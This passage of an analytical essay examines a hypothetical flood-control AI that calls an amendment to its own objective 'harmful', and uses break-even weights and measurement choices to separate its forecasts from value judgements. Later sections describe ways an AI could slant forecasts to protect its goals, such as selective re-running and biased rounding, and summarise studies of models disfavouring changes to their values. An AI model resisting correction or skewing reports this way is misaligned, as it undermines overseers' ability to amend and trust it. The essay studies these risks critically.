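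Independence is controversial. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement (2016)* offers counterexamples to it and defends a revised version. But the case against the AI's verdict needs only the much weaker principle that nobody can settle a dispute about weights by assuming one side's weights.

The next objection is that the old objective isn't just one side's opinion, because an earlier assembly lawfully enacted it, and the AI would be overstepping if it used any other. Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, distinguishes two kinds of authority that this objection confuses. Legitimate *practical* authority is the right to make claims that give others sufficient reason to act, and legitimate *epistemic* authority is the right to make claims that give them sufficient reason to believe something. The earlier vote gave the AI sufficient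 reason to follow P until the law changes, but it didn't make forced moves unimportant, any more than a speed limit of 50 makes it dangerous to drive at 51. The present assembly also has the legal power to vote again. If enactment made an objective the standard for judging its own replacement, no amendment could score higher than the existing objective, and the power to amend would be pointless.

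Still, the earlier vote might be evidence about the right weights. Peter discusses the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns votes between a correct option and a wrong one. If voters choose independently and each is more likely than not to be correct, the majority is too, and its chances improve as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. So an earlier vote to ignore forced moves would be some reason to ignore them. But this reason doesn't depend on the AI's score of 488, and a majority for the amendment today would be the same kind of evidence in the amendment's favour. The earlier assembly may also never have thought about forced moves, in which case the weight of zero is an oversight and isn't evidence of anyone's judgement.

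The amendment's supporters make the same mistake as the AI if they call the amendment an improvement because Q beats P under the new objective. Q is by definition the best policy under that objective, so the result was just as predictable. The objection is correct on this point, but it doesn't justify the AI's warning. Rejecting a criticism because the critic has the same fault is a version of the fallacy *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a neighbour who recommends regular exercise but takes none; her advice may still be good.

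The supporters also have arguments that don't involve a score. They can invite people whom the AI moved last year to describe what happened. Opponents of the amendment can ask whether anybody would accept a hundred more deaths to keep those towns in place. Listeners know that both groups are advocates and can allow for that, but they may mistake the AI's verdict for a neutral finding because they asked the AI for information.

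Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that the old objective may be correct. Suppose that forced moves don't matter when lives and money are at stake. Then the argument is *sound* (valid, with true premises), and the amendment is harmful. It is hard to see why a sound argument would be any worse because some people won't accept it.

All of this is true, but it does little for the AI's argument. Alston thought that a circular argument could justify the belief that eyesight is reliable, as long as eyesight is in fact reliable. Yet he complained, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that such an argument offers us "a stone instead of bread". By the same reasoning, if gazing into a crystal ball is reliable, its record can show that it is. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity? (2016)* argues that he was right to be uneasy, and that his view has worse consequences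 than he realised. The same problem arises with flood protection, because an AI with any other objective could offer an argument of the same form. Whoever has the correct objective has a sound argument, but everyone who is confident of their objective will think that theirs is sound, so the assembly still can't tell whose is.

Being right doesn't always entitle someone to stay confident. Christensen discusses an example from Thomas Kelly in which two equally reliable people study the same evidence. One, called Right, gives a claim a probability of 20 percent, which is what the evidence supports, and the other, called Wrong, gives it 80 percent. Kelly finds it implausible that both should revise their opinions by the same amount. Christensen agrees that Right reasoned better, but thinks she should still move a long way towards Wrong's estimate, because the disagreement is evidence, though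 misleading here, that she may have made a mistake. Similarly, a member who happens to have the correct weights may have to be less sure of them if equally thoughtful colleagues disagree with her.

Some philosophers defend question-begging arguments in special cases, and Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, finds the number of such defences surprising. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments (2002)* attributes to Lippert-Rasmussen the criterion that such an argument is reasonable if the listener has independent reasons to accept its premises, isn't reasoning from them, and has bad reasons for his view of the conclusion. For example, a member might have said for years that no claim to a house outweighs a life, but now back the amendment because his own house is in a town that P would clear. The AI's warning might fairly remind him of what he used to say.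 But then his own earlier reasons should persuade him, and the warning would be no use to a colleague who never shared them.

### The same dispute about democracy

Political philosophers have a similar debate about whether democracies make good decisions. *Epistemic democrats* defend democracy at least partly because they think it tends to make them. To support this claim, they seem to need a standard for good decisions, but citizens often disagree about what that standard should be. Ingham (2013), in *Disagreement and epistemic arguments for democracy*, compares their task to justifying the design of a scientific study. The case for a drug trial should explain why the trial would detect an effect if there were one, without assuming that the drug works. Epistemic democrats would likewise prefer not to presuppose any narrow, controversial view of what democracy should decide. Ingham asks whether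 they can avoid doing so if disagreement about laws and policies is permanent. The flood AI's verdict clearly does presuppose a narrow, controversial standard, like a trial that defines recovery as whatever the old drug does best.

Fabienne Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, objects to defences of democracy based on its outcomes. She says they fix an ideal outcome in advance, such as a particular equal distribution, and value democracy only for how closely it approaches that ideal. She argues that people have good reasons for disagreeing about what is best, so respecting them means letting them take part in evaluating the alternatives.

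Peter adds a dilemma in her 2016 chapter. Suppose a town must decide whether to build a bridge, only the bridge's stability matters, and the town engineer can tell whether it is stable. A vote on its stability would be redundant. More generally, if somebody has the authority to say which decision is correct, we can either follow that person and do without democracy or vote anyway. If we vote, we can't justify voting by its power to find correct decisions. She concludes that the epistemic case for democracy applies where nobody has such authority.

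Whether a floodway will hold is a question like the engineer's, and the AI may well be the best judge of it. How much it matters that people lose their homes is a different sort of question. Even if the AI has special authority on that too, it can't establish that authority by issuing verdicts, for the reason Reid gave about the honest man.

Peter's main example of a question without an authority is a factual one. Experts and citizens persistently disagree about whether a minimum wage would raise unemployment. On her account, a forecaster able to settle that question would remove one of the reasons for putting the policy to a vote. Voters would still have to decide how many lost jobs a higher wage is worth.

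In *Bad Arguments for Democracy #2*, published on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Jason Brennan argues that disagreement about justice doesn't show that there is no objective standard for judging political outcomes. Even without such a standard, he says, fairness wouldn't require democracy, because a coin toss would also be a fair procedure. He imagines telling the mathematician Alan Turing that 85 percent of voters had denied his right to have consensual sex with another man. Brennan says Turing would still have that right and the voters would owe him an apology.

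This argument doesn't refute Peter's, which is about who has the authority to say what is correct and doesn't deny that there is a correct answer. But it does mean the amendment's supporters can't argue that all weights are equally good because people disagree about them, or that a lawful vote makes the new weights right. The rival faction's proposal to reward the AI for forcing people to move might also pass lawfully, and it might be a terrible idea even though the AI's warning against it would also beg the question.

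David Estlund argues, as Peter reports it, that there may be political truths and some people may know them better than others, but that reasonable citizens should refuse to surrender their moral judgement to anyone on important matters. A member who agreed could believe that the old objective was correct and still deny that the AI's verdict should decide the vote.

Showing that the warning begs the question removes one reason to vote against the amendment, but it doesn't provide a reason to vote for it. A member who became more confident in the amendment just because the argument against it was bad would also be making a mistake.

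## Separating predicted deaths and output from the value put on them

Without weights on the outcomes, the flood AI's warning consists of three predictions. If the assembly passes the amendment, floods will kill 100 more people, output will be 2 billion lower, and 36,000 fewer people will have to leave their homes. Supporters and opponents can both accept these figures, but the figures are in different units, so members can't decide how to vote from them alone. Members need to see how the predictions bear on the decision without letting the AI decide how much a forced move matters.

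### The break-even weight

The two sides disagree about forced moves, but both put a death at 10 million in money, so they agree that the extra deaths and the lost output together cost 3 billion. In return, 36,000 people keep their homes. If *w* is the weight on each forced move, the amendment is neither better nor worse when

*36,000 × w = 3 billion, so w = 3 billion ÷ 36,000 ≈ 83,000*

This is the *break-even weight*. Anyone who thinks a forced move matters more than 83,000 in money should prefer policy Q, and anyone who thinks it matters less should prefer P. The figure applies only to the choice between those two policies. If the assembly rewrote the bill with a weight of 90,000, the AI might find a third policy, and someone would have to recalculate the break-even weight.

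The 3 billion is the same figure that led the AI to call the amendment harmful. It can serve here as a price because the old objective gives no weight to forced moves, the outcome in dispute. If the old objective had already subtracted 20,000 for each forced move, the loss under it would have been 2.28 billion. Dividing that by 36,000 gives about 63,000, and adding back the 20,000 gives 83,000 again.

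The AI's verdict was predictable, and the break-even weight is partly predictable too. An AI that optimises perfectly switches to Q only if Q scores at least as well as P at the new weight of 100,000, so the break-even weight had to fall between zero and 100,000. Where it falls in that range depends on the facts. A member who would give a forced move a weight of 50,000 should vote yes if the break-even weight is 10,000 and no if it is 83,000. A member who would give it a weight of 150,000 would vote yes in both cases, so she doesn't need to know the break-even weight.

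US regulators already do sums of this kind. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, describes break-even analysis as standard federal practice when an agency cannot quantify a rule's benefits. Under Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on regulatory analysis, agencies should ask how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. The guidance dates from 2003, and the budget office replaced it in 2023 and reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents the method as a way for analysts to help with a value judgement that officials must still make.

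Sunstein's main example is a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million, and could price only $265 million to $396 million of its benefits. The department went ahead anyway, pointing out that many of the victims would be small children, that the driver might be the child's own parent, and that the cameras would make parking easier. Sunstein estimates the shortfall at $200 million or more on most reasonable assumptions, but the department never formally asked whether the unpriced benefits were worth that much.

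He also warns that a break-even figure on its own may be little more than a hunch, and suggests looking for upper and lower bounds or for similar cases that already have a price. The value of an evacuation in the Dutch surveys was about €2,500. Evacuees usually go home, so a permanent move is presumably worse, and €2,500 might serve as a lower bound for it. The weight on a death is a plausible upper bound. The break-even weight of 83,000 lies far inside this range, so the bounds don't settle the vote. If it had been 1,000, the lower bound alone would have made a strong case for the amendment.

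Sometimes the members will disagree about a second weight as well. If *d* is the weight on a death in money, the break-even condition becomes

*36,000 × w = 2 billion + 100 × d*

With *d* at 10 million, *w* is 83,000 as before. At 7 million, close to the Dutch figure, *w* falls to 75,000. At 16 million it reaches 100,000, the amendment's own weight, so somebody who puts a death at more than 16 million should oppose the amendment even if she accepts its weight on forced moves. Plotting *w* against *d* gives the assembly a line instead of a single number, and each member can see which side of it her own values fall on.

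The same arithmetic shows how much factual uncertainty matters. If the extra deaths could range from 50 to 150, the break-even weight ranges from about 69,000 to 97,000. A member whose weight is 100,000 doesn't need a more precise forecast unless she thinks the extra deaths could exceed 160. For a colleague whose weight is 80,000, a more precise hydrological forecast could determine how they vote.

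Some people will refuse to put any price on a home. Sunstein grants that human goods differ in kind, and that a sum of money doesn't capture what dignity or safety means to people. He defends pricing on practical grounds, because whatever a government decides, it will spend some particular amount on a goal. The assembly can't avoid the trade-off either, because it has to vote for or against giving up 3 billion to spare 36,000 people a forced move. A member who objects to dividing the first figure by the second can use the two totals instead.

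### Agreeing on what would prove a forecast wrong

The break-even weight is only as reliable as the predictions used to calculate it. Members can test whether a statement is a factual forecast by asking whether people who disagree about the amendment could agree beforehand on what would prove the statement wrong.

"The amendment is harmful" fails the test because both sides could watch the same 20 years of floods and evacuations and still disagree about whether the AI had been right. "Floods will kill an unacceptable number of people" also fails, even though it sounds like a prediction. "If the amendment passes, about 1,000 people will die in floods over the next 20 years" can pass the test, but only after the two sides choose a register of deaths, decide whether it should include a fatal heart attack during an evacuation, and agree how far from 1,000 the total must be for the forecast to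 count as wrong.

The figure of 100 *extra* deaths is harder to test, because the country will follow either P or Q and nobody will see what the other would have done. The AI can make a separate forecast for each policy, but only the forecast for the policy that the country follows can be tested, so the difference between the two still depends on the AI's world model. Members can check that model indirectly by asking for predictions that can be tested under either policy, such as the height of the spring flood at a particular bridge.

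The AI's figure of 1,000 deaths is an average, so a single bad storm could double the toll without showing that the figure was wrong. It would help if the AI gave ranges. If it assigns each range an 80 percent chance of containing the result, about eight in ten ranges should do so over many forecasts. If only half do, the AI is overconfident, and members can establish this without discussing what anybody values.

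Bets do a similar job. Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* argues that betting makes people clarify what they are disputing and raises the cost of being wrong. It also argues that a long record of winning is a sign of good judgement, though one bet proves little. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom it argues against, sees no such value in bets. His sharpest argument is that anyone with real foresight ought to own a successful hedge fund. Even if he is right about what bets show of a person's judgement, they still clarify a dispute. Two people trying to write the terms of a bet on whether the amendment is "harmful" will soon find that they can't.

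The test identifies what kind of statement the AI has made, but a forecast that passes can still be false or skewed by the AI's goals. It can also contain value judgements that both sides have accepted without noticing.

### Judgements inside a death count

Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) argue in *Science, Values, and Risk* that even choosing a measure for deaths takes judgement. They borrow an example from coal mining, where accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply between 1950 and 1970 while accidental deaths per employee rose slightly. Both can happen if each miner digs much more coal. A government that needs a certain amount of coal may care more about deaths per ton, and a union leader about deaths per employee.

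The flood forecast can also show deaths rising by one measure and falling by another. Suppose 100,000 people live on the flood plains and all the deaths occur among those who stay. Policy P moves 40,000 people away, and 900 of the 60,000 who stay die, or 15 in every thousand. Policy Q moves only 4,000, and 1,000 of the 96,000 who stay die, or about 10 in every thousand. The amendment increases the number of deaths but lowers the death rate among those who stay.

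The *time horizon* is how far ahead the AI looks. Suppose its forecast covers 20 years. Clearing the towns under P kills some frail residents early on, but the wider rivers save lives later. Policy Q leads to 20 fewer deaths than P in the first ten years and 120 more in the next ten. An AI that looked only ten years ahead would report that the amendment saves lives.

*Discounting* gives later results less weight than earlier ones. At a yearly rate *r*, a death *t* years from now counts as 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* of a death today. If the 20 avoided deaths all fall in year 5 and the 120 extra ones in year 15, the total is

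*−20 ÷ (1 + r)⁵ + 120 ÷ (1 + r)¹⁵*

This comes to 100 with no discounting, about 71 at 2 percent and about 29 at 7 percent. Governments change such rates for reasons that have little to do with the outcomes they forecast. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* recounts that the Biden administration replaced the US rates of 3 and 7 percent with a single rate of 2 percent in 2023, and that President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) likewise revoked the 2023 version of a companion circular on discount rates and restored the 1992 version.

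Discounting money has a factual basis, since a billion invested today will usually be worth more in 15 years. Whether a death in 15 years matters less than a death now is a question of value, and a forecaster who reports a single total of "29 extra deaths" has already answered it. Reporting the undiscounted deaths for each year would let the members answer it themselves.

The word "more" also requires a *comparison case*, and the AI uses P. If floods killed 1,300 people over the past 20 years, supporters of the amendment could truthfully say that Q will mean 300 fewer deaths than before, while opponents say that it will mean 100 more than P would. P is the natural comparison for a vote, because the country will get P if the amendment fails. But a member who thinks the AI should never have started clearing towns may want to compare Q with a third policy that spends more on dikes.

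Choices like this can sway people even when the information is the same. Kunreuther and Slovic cite an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read the chances of surviving for various lengths of time, and others read the same figures as chances of dying. The share choosing radiation was 44 percent with one wording and 18 percent with the other, and doctors were as susceptible as everyone else. A forecast of flood deaths could give both the chance of surviving and the chance of dying, but it would still have to put one first.

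Even with the period, the rate and the comparison settled, the AI could count life-years instead of lives. Suppose the 900 people who die under P would have lived another 45 years on average, because many of them are workers digging the floodways, while the 1,000 who die under Q are mostly older people in the towns and would have lived another 38. The deaths under P then add up to 40,500 lost years of life, and those under Q to 38,000. The predictions are the same, but by this count the amendment does better on deaths as well as on forced moves.

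Counting lives is no more factual than counting life-years. Counting lives gives the death of a man of 80 the same weight as the death of a girl of 8, while counting life-years gives hers more. The Department of Transportation leaned towards the second view when it suggested that the standard value of a life might be too low for small children. Kunreuther and Slovic list other differences that a total conceals, such as whether the victims accepted the risk, and whether 50 deaths in separate car accidents are equivalent to 50 in one plane crash. Under Q, some of the dead would be people who chose to stay in a town that P would have cleared, and members might disagree about whether this makes the government less to blame for their deaths.

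### Judgements inside an output figure

"Output falls by 2 billion" involves more judgement than "deaths rise by 100", because output is a total of unlike things. To add them up, the AI needs a weight for each, which is normally its price. For example, in an economy that produces only care and goods, care might rise from 100 units to 120 while its price rises from 1 to 2, and goods might fall from 100 units to 85 while their price falls from 2 to 1.

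| | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At old prices (care 1, goods 2) | 100 + 200 = 300 | 120 + 170 = 290 | −3.3% |
| At new prices (care 2, goods 1) | 200 + 100 = 300 | 240 + 85 = 325 | +8.3% |

People can agree on the number of units and still disagree about whether the economy grew. Statisticians sometimes average the two answers, and the geometric mean gives growth of 2.3 percent. This convention is sensible, but it doesn't establish which prices were right.

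The choice could easily decide the vote on the amendment. Suppose the AI forecasts a loss of 2 billion at the old prices, and new prices would turn it into a gain of 1 billion. That gain would exactly offset the 100 deaths, so the break-even weight on a forced move would drop from 83,000 to zero.

Official statisticians usually deal with changing prices by *chaining*, which means measuring growth over each short period with that period's prices and then linking the results. In *Welfare and Output With Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, Baqaee and Burstein (2023) show that when people's tastes change, chained real GDP (total output adjusted for inflation) can depend on the order in which changes in supply and demand occur. It can even differ between two dates on which every price and quantity is the same.

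In the care economy, for example, suppose care first rises to 120 and goods fall to 85 while the old prices hold, so output falls from 300 to 290. Tastes then shift towards care, and the new prices take over. Next, both quantities return to 100, which at the new prices is a fall in output from 325 to 300. Finally, tastes and prices return to what they were. Everything is now as it was at the start, but the chained index is (290 ÷ 300) × (300 ÷ 325), or about 0.89, which implies that the economy has shrunk by 11 percent.

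Baqaee and Burstein therefore keep tastes fixed when they compare two dates. Their baseline measure is the change in a person's initial income, at initial prices, that would make her as well off as she is at the end, judging both situations by her *final* tastes. They hold that choices can't show whether a person is better off with her new tastes than she was with her old ones, because choices reveal how she ranks goods, not tastes. Any comparison has to use one set of tastes, for much the same reason that the AI must score P and Q by the same objective.

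They choose final tastes because they think current preferences are more relevant than past ones when comparing the present with the past. They acknowledge that initial tastes would generally give a different answer and are more convenient for looking ahead, when nobody yet knows the final spending pattern. For an assembly that hasn't voted yet, today's preferences are the initial ones, so the argument doesn't clearly favour either side.

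The difference can be large. Measured US productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and other inputs combined, grew by 60 percent between 1947 and 2014, while spending shifted towards industries with slow productivity growth. If the shift came entirely from changing tastes and rising incomes, growth by Baqaee and Burstein's baseline measure was 47 percent. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes the economists Stephen Redding and David Weinstein, who say the trouble with converting spending into welfare is that economists know too many ways of doing it.

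The flood AI could avoid some of the trouble by reporting the parts of output separately, with care up by 20 units and goods down by 15. But "care" is itself a total of different services, such as surgery and childcare, and an assembly can't read a forecast that lists every good and service separately. The AI therefore has to add unlike things together, and it should state which prices it used and whether other reasonable prices would change whether total output rises or falls.

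### Choosing which outcomes to list

Somebody had to choose the three rows of the forecast in the example. If the AI had listed only the outcomes included in its objective, the assembly would have seen 100 more deaths and 2 billion less output, with nothing to weigh against them. Each figure would have been accurate, but nobody could have calculated a break-even weight.

A recent American dispute concerns an omission of this kind. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on the turbines that power plants use to burn fossil fuels. The agency had for years put a money value on the lives saved by reducing soot and ozone, but the study behind the rule, EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), does not. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the agency will leave these values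 out for now. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* quotes the agency's explanation that its earlier practice often gave the public "a false sense of precision".

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method of pricing risks to life, told Carrier Management (2026) that using a value of zero for expected lives saved was unprecedented. An agency spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that declining to put a price on health is not the same as ignoring it.

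The spokesperson has a point in principle. A forecast of "200 fewer deaths" with no price attached doesn't value those deaths at zero or any other amount, so it stays factual and leaves the reader to weigh them. But readers can't apply a price of their own if the forecast also omits the number of deaths. Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* complains that the agency reported the costs and savings to businesses with no corresponding figures for premature deaths or hospital admissions. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, quotes a warning that a calculation of net benefits can mislead when it omits important effects.

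No forecast can list everything. Q might spare a medieval church, flood a nesting site or add ten minutes to a bus route, and an AI that includes the church and omits the birds has made a judgement about what deserves attention. The US National Academies point out that a description of risk built around one perspective will be inadequate for people with a different one. To remedy this, Kunreuther and Slovic favour involving the public in designing the assessment, not only in reacting to it. In the assembly, each side could name the outcomes it wants the forecast to cover before the AI makes any predictions.

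### Words that describe and judge

Suppose the AI adds a fourth row, "disorder", and predicts more of it under Q. The word could refer to protests, looting or traffic jams, and it also implies that these are bad. A member who thinks residents would be right to protest would not call their protest disorder. "Harm" can similarly mean broken bones or whatever makes a person's life go worse, and the second meaning requires a view about what makes a life go well.

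Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, denies that an evaluative word can always be split into a neutral description and an attitude of disapproval. Splitting "disorder" this way would let the AI forecast something neutral, such as the number of road blockades, and leave out the disapproval. Putnam's main example is "cruel", which a historian can use to describe a Roman emperor and a parent can use to condemn a teacher. The philosopher R. M. Hare seemed to suggest that its descriptive part is "causing deep suffering" and that the rest is disapproval. Putnam replies that surgeons before the age of anaesthetics caused terrible pain without being cruel, and that someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to prevent her from using her talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. He adds that "suffering" does not simply mean "pain"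 and is itself evaluative. He concludes that nobody can say which acts are cruel without at least imagining the point of view from which cruelty is wrong.

In the flood example, "forced" is such a word, although forced moves seem easy to count. Suppose a family accepts a generous payment for its house knowing that the AI will clear the town next year regardless. Whether the AI forced the family out depends partly on what people are entitled to refuse, so the AI can't settle the question by looking more closely at the family. If half of the 36,000 moves are cases like this and the assembly decides to exclude them, the break-even weight doubles to about 167,000, which is more than the new objective's 100,000.

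### Whether facts and values can be separated

Putnam also argues more broadly that scientists choose between theories partly for their simplicity and coherence, which are values too, although not ethical ones. No one can independently check that simple theories tend to be true, because the check would itself rely on preferring some theories to others. If he is right, even a forecast containing no loaded words, such as the AI's forecast of river levels, depends on values.

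Cowen makes a related complaint about the economist Robin Hanson, who wants voters to choose a nation's goals while betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. Hanson's slogan, as he told Clearer Thinking, is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". In Marginal Revolution's *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), Cowen answers that values and beliefs can't "be so easily separated". He thinks Hanson is too attached to the division between facts and values, and too confident that people can state facts independently of their theories and frameworks. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had never said the separation was easy.

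These arguments rule out a forecast entirely free of values, but the assembly needs much less than that. Putnam insists that a distinction is not a dichotomy. He compares the difference between ethical and other judgements to the difference between chemical and non-chemical ones, which is useful for some purposes even though it tells us nothing deep about either group. He attacks the claim that every statement falls on one side or the other, and especially the further claim that people can't reason about values. Calculating a break-even weight requires neither claim. Members who know that the figure is 83,000 can still give reasons for thinking that a home is or isn't worth that much.

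It also matters which values enter a forecast. Supporters and opponents of the amendment presumably both want simple and coherent theories of how rivers behave, so that preference favours neither side, but the weight put on forced moves does favour one. The forecast "the river will rise above six metres at the old bridge" depends only on values that everyone in the assembly shares. "A hundred more deaths over 20 years" depends on a few values that some members might question, "2 billion less output" depends on more of them, and "more disorder" on more still. Calling the amendment "harmful" depends on the weight given to forced moves, which is what the assembly is voting on.

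Kunreuther and Slovic draw the more radical conclusion that there is no such thing as "real risk" or "objective risk", although the dangers are real, and that people must negotiate what counts as risk in each case. Their examples support the claim that someone has to choose a measure, but they don't show that nothing is left to discover after that. A union leader and a minister who have agreed to measure deaths per miner may still be surprised by the number.

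Where a judgement remains, the AI can repeat the calculation under each possible answer. If the lost output and the avoided moves all fall in the first year, and the members accept the old prices for output, the different ways of counting the extra deaths give the following results.

| How the AI counts the extra deaths | Extra deaths | Break-even weight on a forced move |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20 years, no discounting | 100 | 83,000 |
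| Over 20 years, discounted at 2 percent | 71 | 75,000 |
| Over 20 years, discounted at 7 percent | 29 | 64,000 |
| Over the first 10 years only | −20 | 50,000 |

A member who puts a forced move at more than 83,000 should vote for the amendment whichever row of the table she prefers, and one who puts it below 50,000 should vote against it. Neither has to settle the question of discounting first. A member who puts it at 70,000 does have to decide how much deaths in the distant future matter, because her vote depends on it.

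## Whether an AI's goals distort its factual predictions

The flood AI has spent years working towards its old objective, and its predictions might be biased towards that objective even after it leaves out all the weights. Any such bias would also affect the break-even weight.

### How a goal can skew a prediction

A goal can skew an AI's forecast without making the AI lie, for example by affecting which possibilities it examines. Suppose that under policy Q, a dike in a crowded town has an even chance of failing. Q would lead to 1,400 deaths in total if the dike fails and 600 if it holds, an average of 1,000. An AI devoted to preventing deaths might study that failure in great detail but assume that the clearances under P will go smoothly. Possibilities tend to seem more likely when they have been worked out in detail. If the AI then estimated the chance of failure at 70 percent, it would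 predict 1,160 deaths, and the break-even weight would rise to about 128,000.

The goal also determines which facts are worth finding out. Forced moves don't affect the old score, so an AI that focuses on raising that score has no reason to count them carefully. It might survey every riverbank but only guess how many families would have to leave. If Q spared 45,000 people instead of 36,000, the break-even weight would be 67,000.

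An AI can bias an estimate by choosing when to stop checking it. Suppose the true number of extra deaths is 100, and each run of a hydrological model is equally likely to give 80 or 120. The AI accepts 120 straight away, but whenever it gets 80, it runs the model again and reports the second result instead. It will report 120 three times out of four, and its reports will average 110, even though none of the runs is faulty.

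Engineers who are unsure of a figure often err on the side of caution, but which direction is cautious depends on what they are trying to protect. The flood AI might round the lost output up from 2 billion to 2.5 billion, the extra deaths up from 100 to 130, and the avoided moves down from 36,000 to 32,000. These modest changes together raise the break-even weight to about 119,000. A member who values avoiding a forced move at 100,000 would now vote no.

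An AI's forecasts can be distorted even when it has no motive to distort them. Suppose P and Q would score the same by the old objective, and the AI's estimate of each is equally likely to be 3 billion too high or 3 billion too low. The AI adopts whichever looks better. Half the time the errors match and the policies look equal, and the other half the AI adopts a policy that looks 6 billion better than its rival. On average, it will therefore forecast that abandoning its chosen policy would lower the score by 3 billion, when the score would not actually change. After the country has followed the chosen policy for some years, experience can correct the estimate for that policy, but nobody observes the results of the rejected policy, so the error in its estimate can persist.

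### Whether language models object to new values

An AI with no preference about its own values would have little motive to exaggerate the harm of changing them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. They showed 23 models pairs of written outcomes from a set of 500 and asked which outcome each model preferred. They then fitted an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ²* to every outcome, so that the chance of a model choosing *x* over *y* was

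*Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))*

Here *Φ* turns a number into a probability. It gives 50 percent at 0 and 84 percent at 1.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models accept changes to their values by describing futures in which a model's ranking of two outcomes had flipped. The severity of a flip is the gap between the two outcomes' utilities, so swapping outcomes with utilities of 2 and −1 has a severity of 3. The researchers then measured the utility the model assigned to each of these futures relative to the other outcomes. Their "corrigibility score" is the correlation between a flip's severity and its utility, so a low score means that a model tends to assign lower utility to more severe flips. The score fell as models got larger.

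An agent that judges futures by its present values would produce the same pattern, because it loses more when those values change more. But Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show that models actively resist such changes. The researchers also asked the models only about their preferences, not their predictions, and a model could dislike an amendment but still forecast its results accurately.

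Later studies have found mixed evidence for these preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the measurement on seven models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 percent of choices not used in the fitting. But it also reports a gap between the models' stated preferences and their behaviour. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used 100 "ladders" of statements that vary by degree, on which a coherent model should favour each step more than the one before. It concludes that models are less coherent than earlier work had suggested.

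A model's preferences also depend on the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues had five models choose between 50 outcomes, either in answer to a bare question or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking hardly changed, but about 61 percent of outcomes shifted significantly in rank between at least two settings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. Training can also change such preferences. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), some models trained on statements about their own identity became more likely to reject modifications, though again only in hypothetical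 choices.

### Whether wanting an outcome makes it seem likelier

Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether desires affect the probabilities a model gives. They told four models that simulations gave an event a 25, 50 or 75 percent chance, then asked how likely it was. In some versions, the model played a character who badly wanted the event to happen or not to happen. The models showed no wishful thinking when the event was drawing a ball from an urn. But in a football scenario with a stated chance of 50 percent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave an average of 66.5 percent for outcomes its character badly wanted and 40 percent for those it dreaded.

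In a second experiment, the researchers told ten models that the character felt "really hopeful" and asked them to let the character's emotions guide them. Three models now showed wishful thinking even about the urn. Claude Opus 3 gave 65.7 percent for desirable draws and 35.5 percent for undesirable ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and they may have been acting the part well. But instructions that cast the flood AI as the guardian of the river valleys would also give it a part to play.

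In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reran four experiments in which party loyalty and similar pressures had swayed people's political opinions. They tested ten models, without assigning them characters to play, and found no strong match between the models' responses and the human subjects'. But they measured support for policies and ratings of arguments, not predictions.

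Published economic findings can be used to test for political leanings in factual predictions. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, collected 878 results on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers, and one side was correct. For example, the two sides might disagree about whether a minimum wage raises or lowers employment. The researchers asked 20 models to predict the direction of each effect. The models were right 70.3 percent of the time when the interventionist expectation was correct and 59.8 percent of the time when the free-market expectation was correct. Seventeen of the 20 had a gap in this direction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 leaned slightly the other way. The gap was 20 points in healthcare and 1 point in trade.

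This gap may arise because the models learned which kind of finding is more common, not because their values affected their predictions. The interventionist expectation was correct in 57.7 percent of the cases, and when the models chose one side's answer, they chose the interventionist one 59.5 percent of the time. A model with no information about any particular study that guessed in that proportion would be right on 59.5 percent of the interventionist cases and 40.5 percent of the market ones, which is a wider gap than the models actually showed. Lee and colleagues also did not measure the models' own values, so they could not show that models with stronger views made more slanted predictions.

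Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle whether an AI's goals distort its predictions about amending those goals. Researchers would give copies of one model different objectives, ask each copy to predict the factual results of replacing its objective, then replace it and compare the predictions with what happened.

### How well AI predicts the effects of policies

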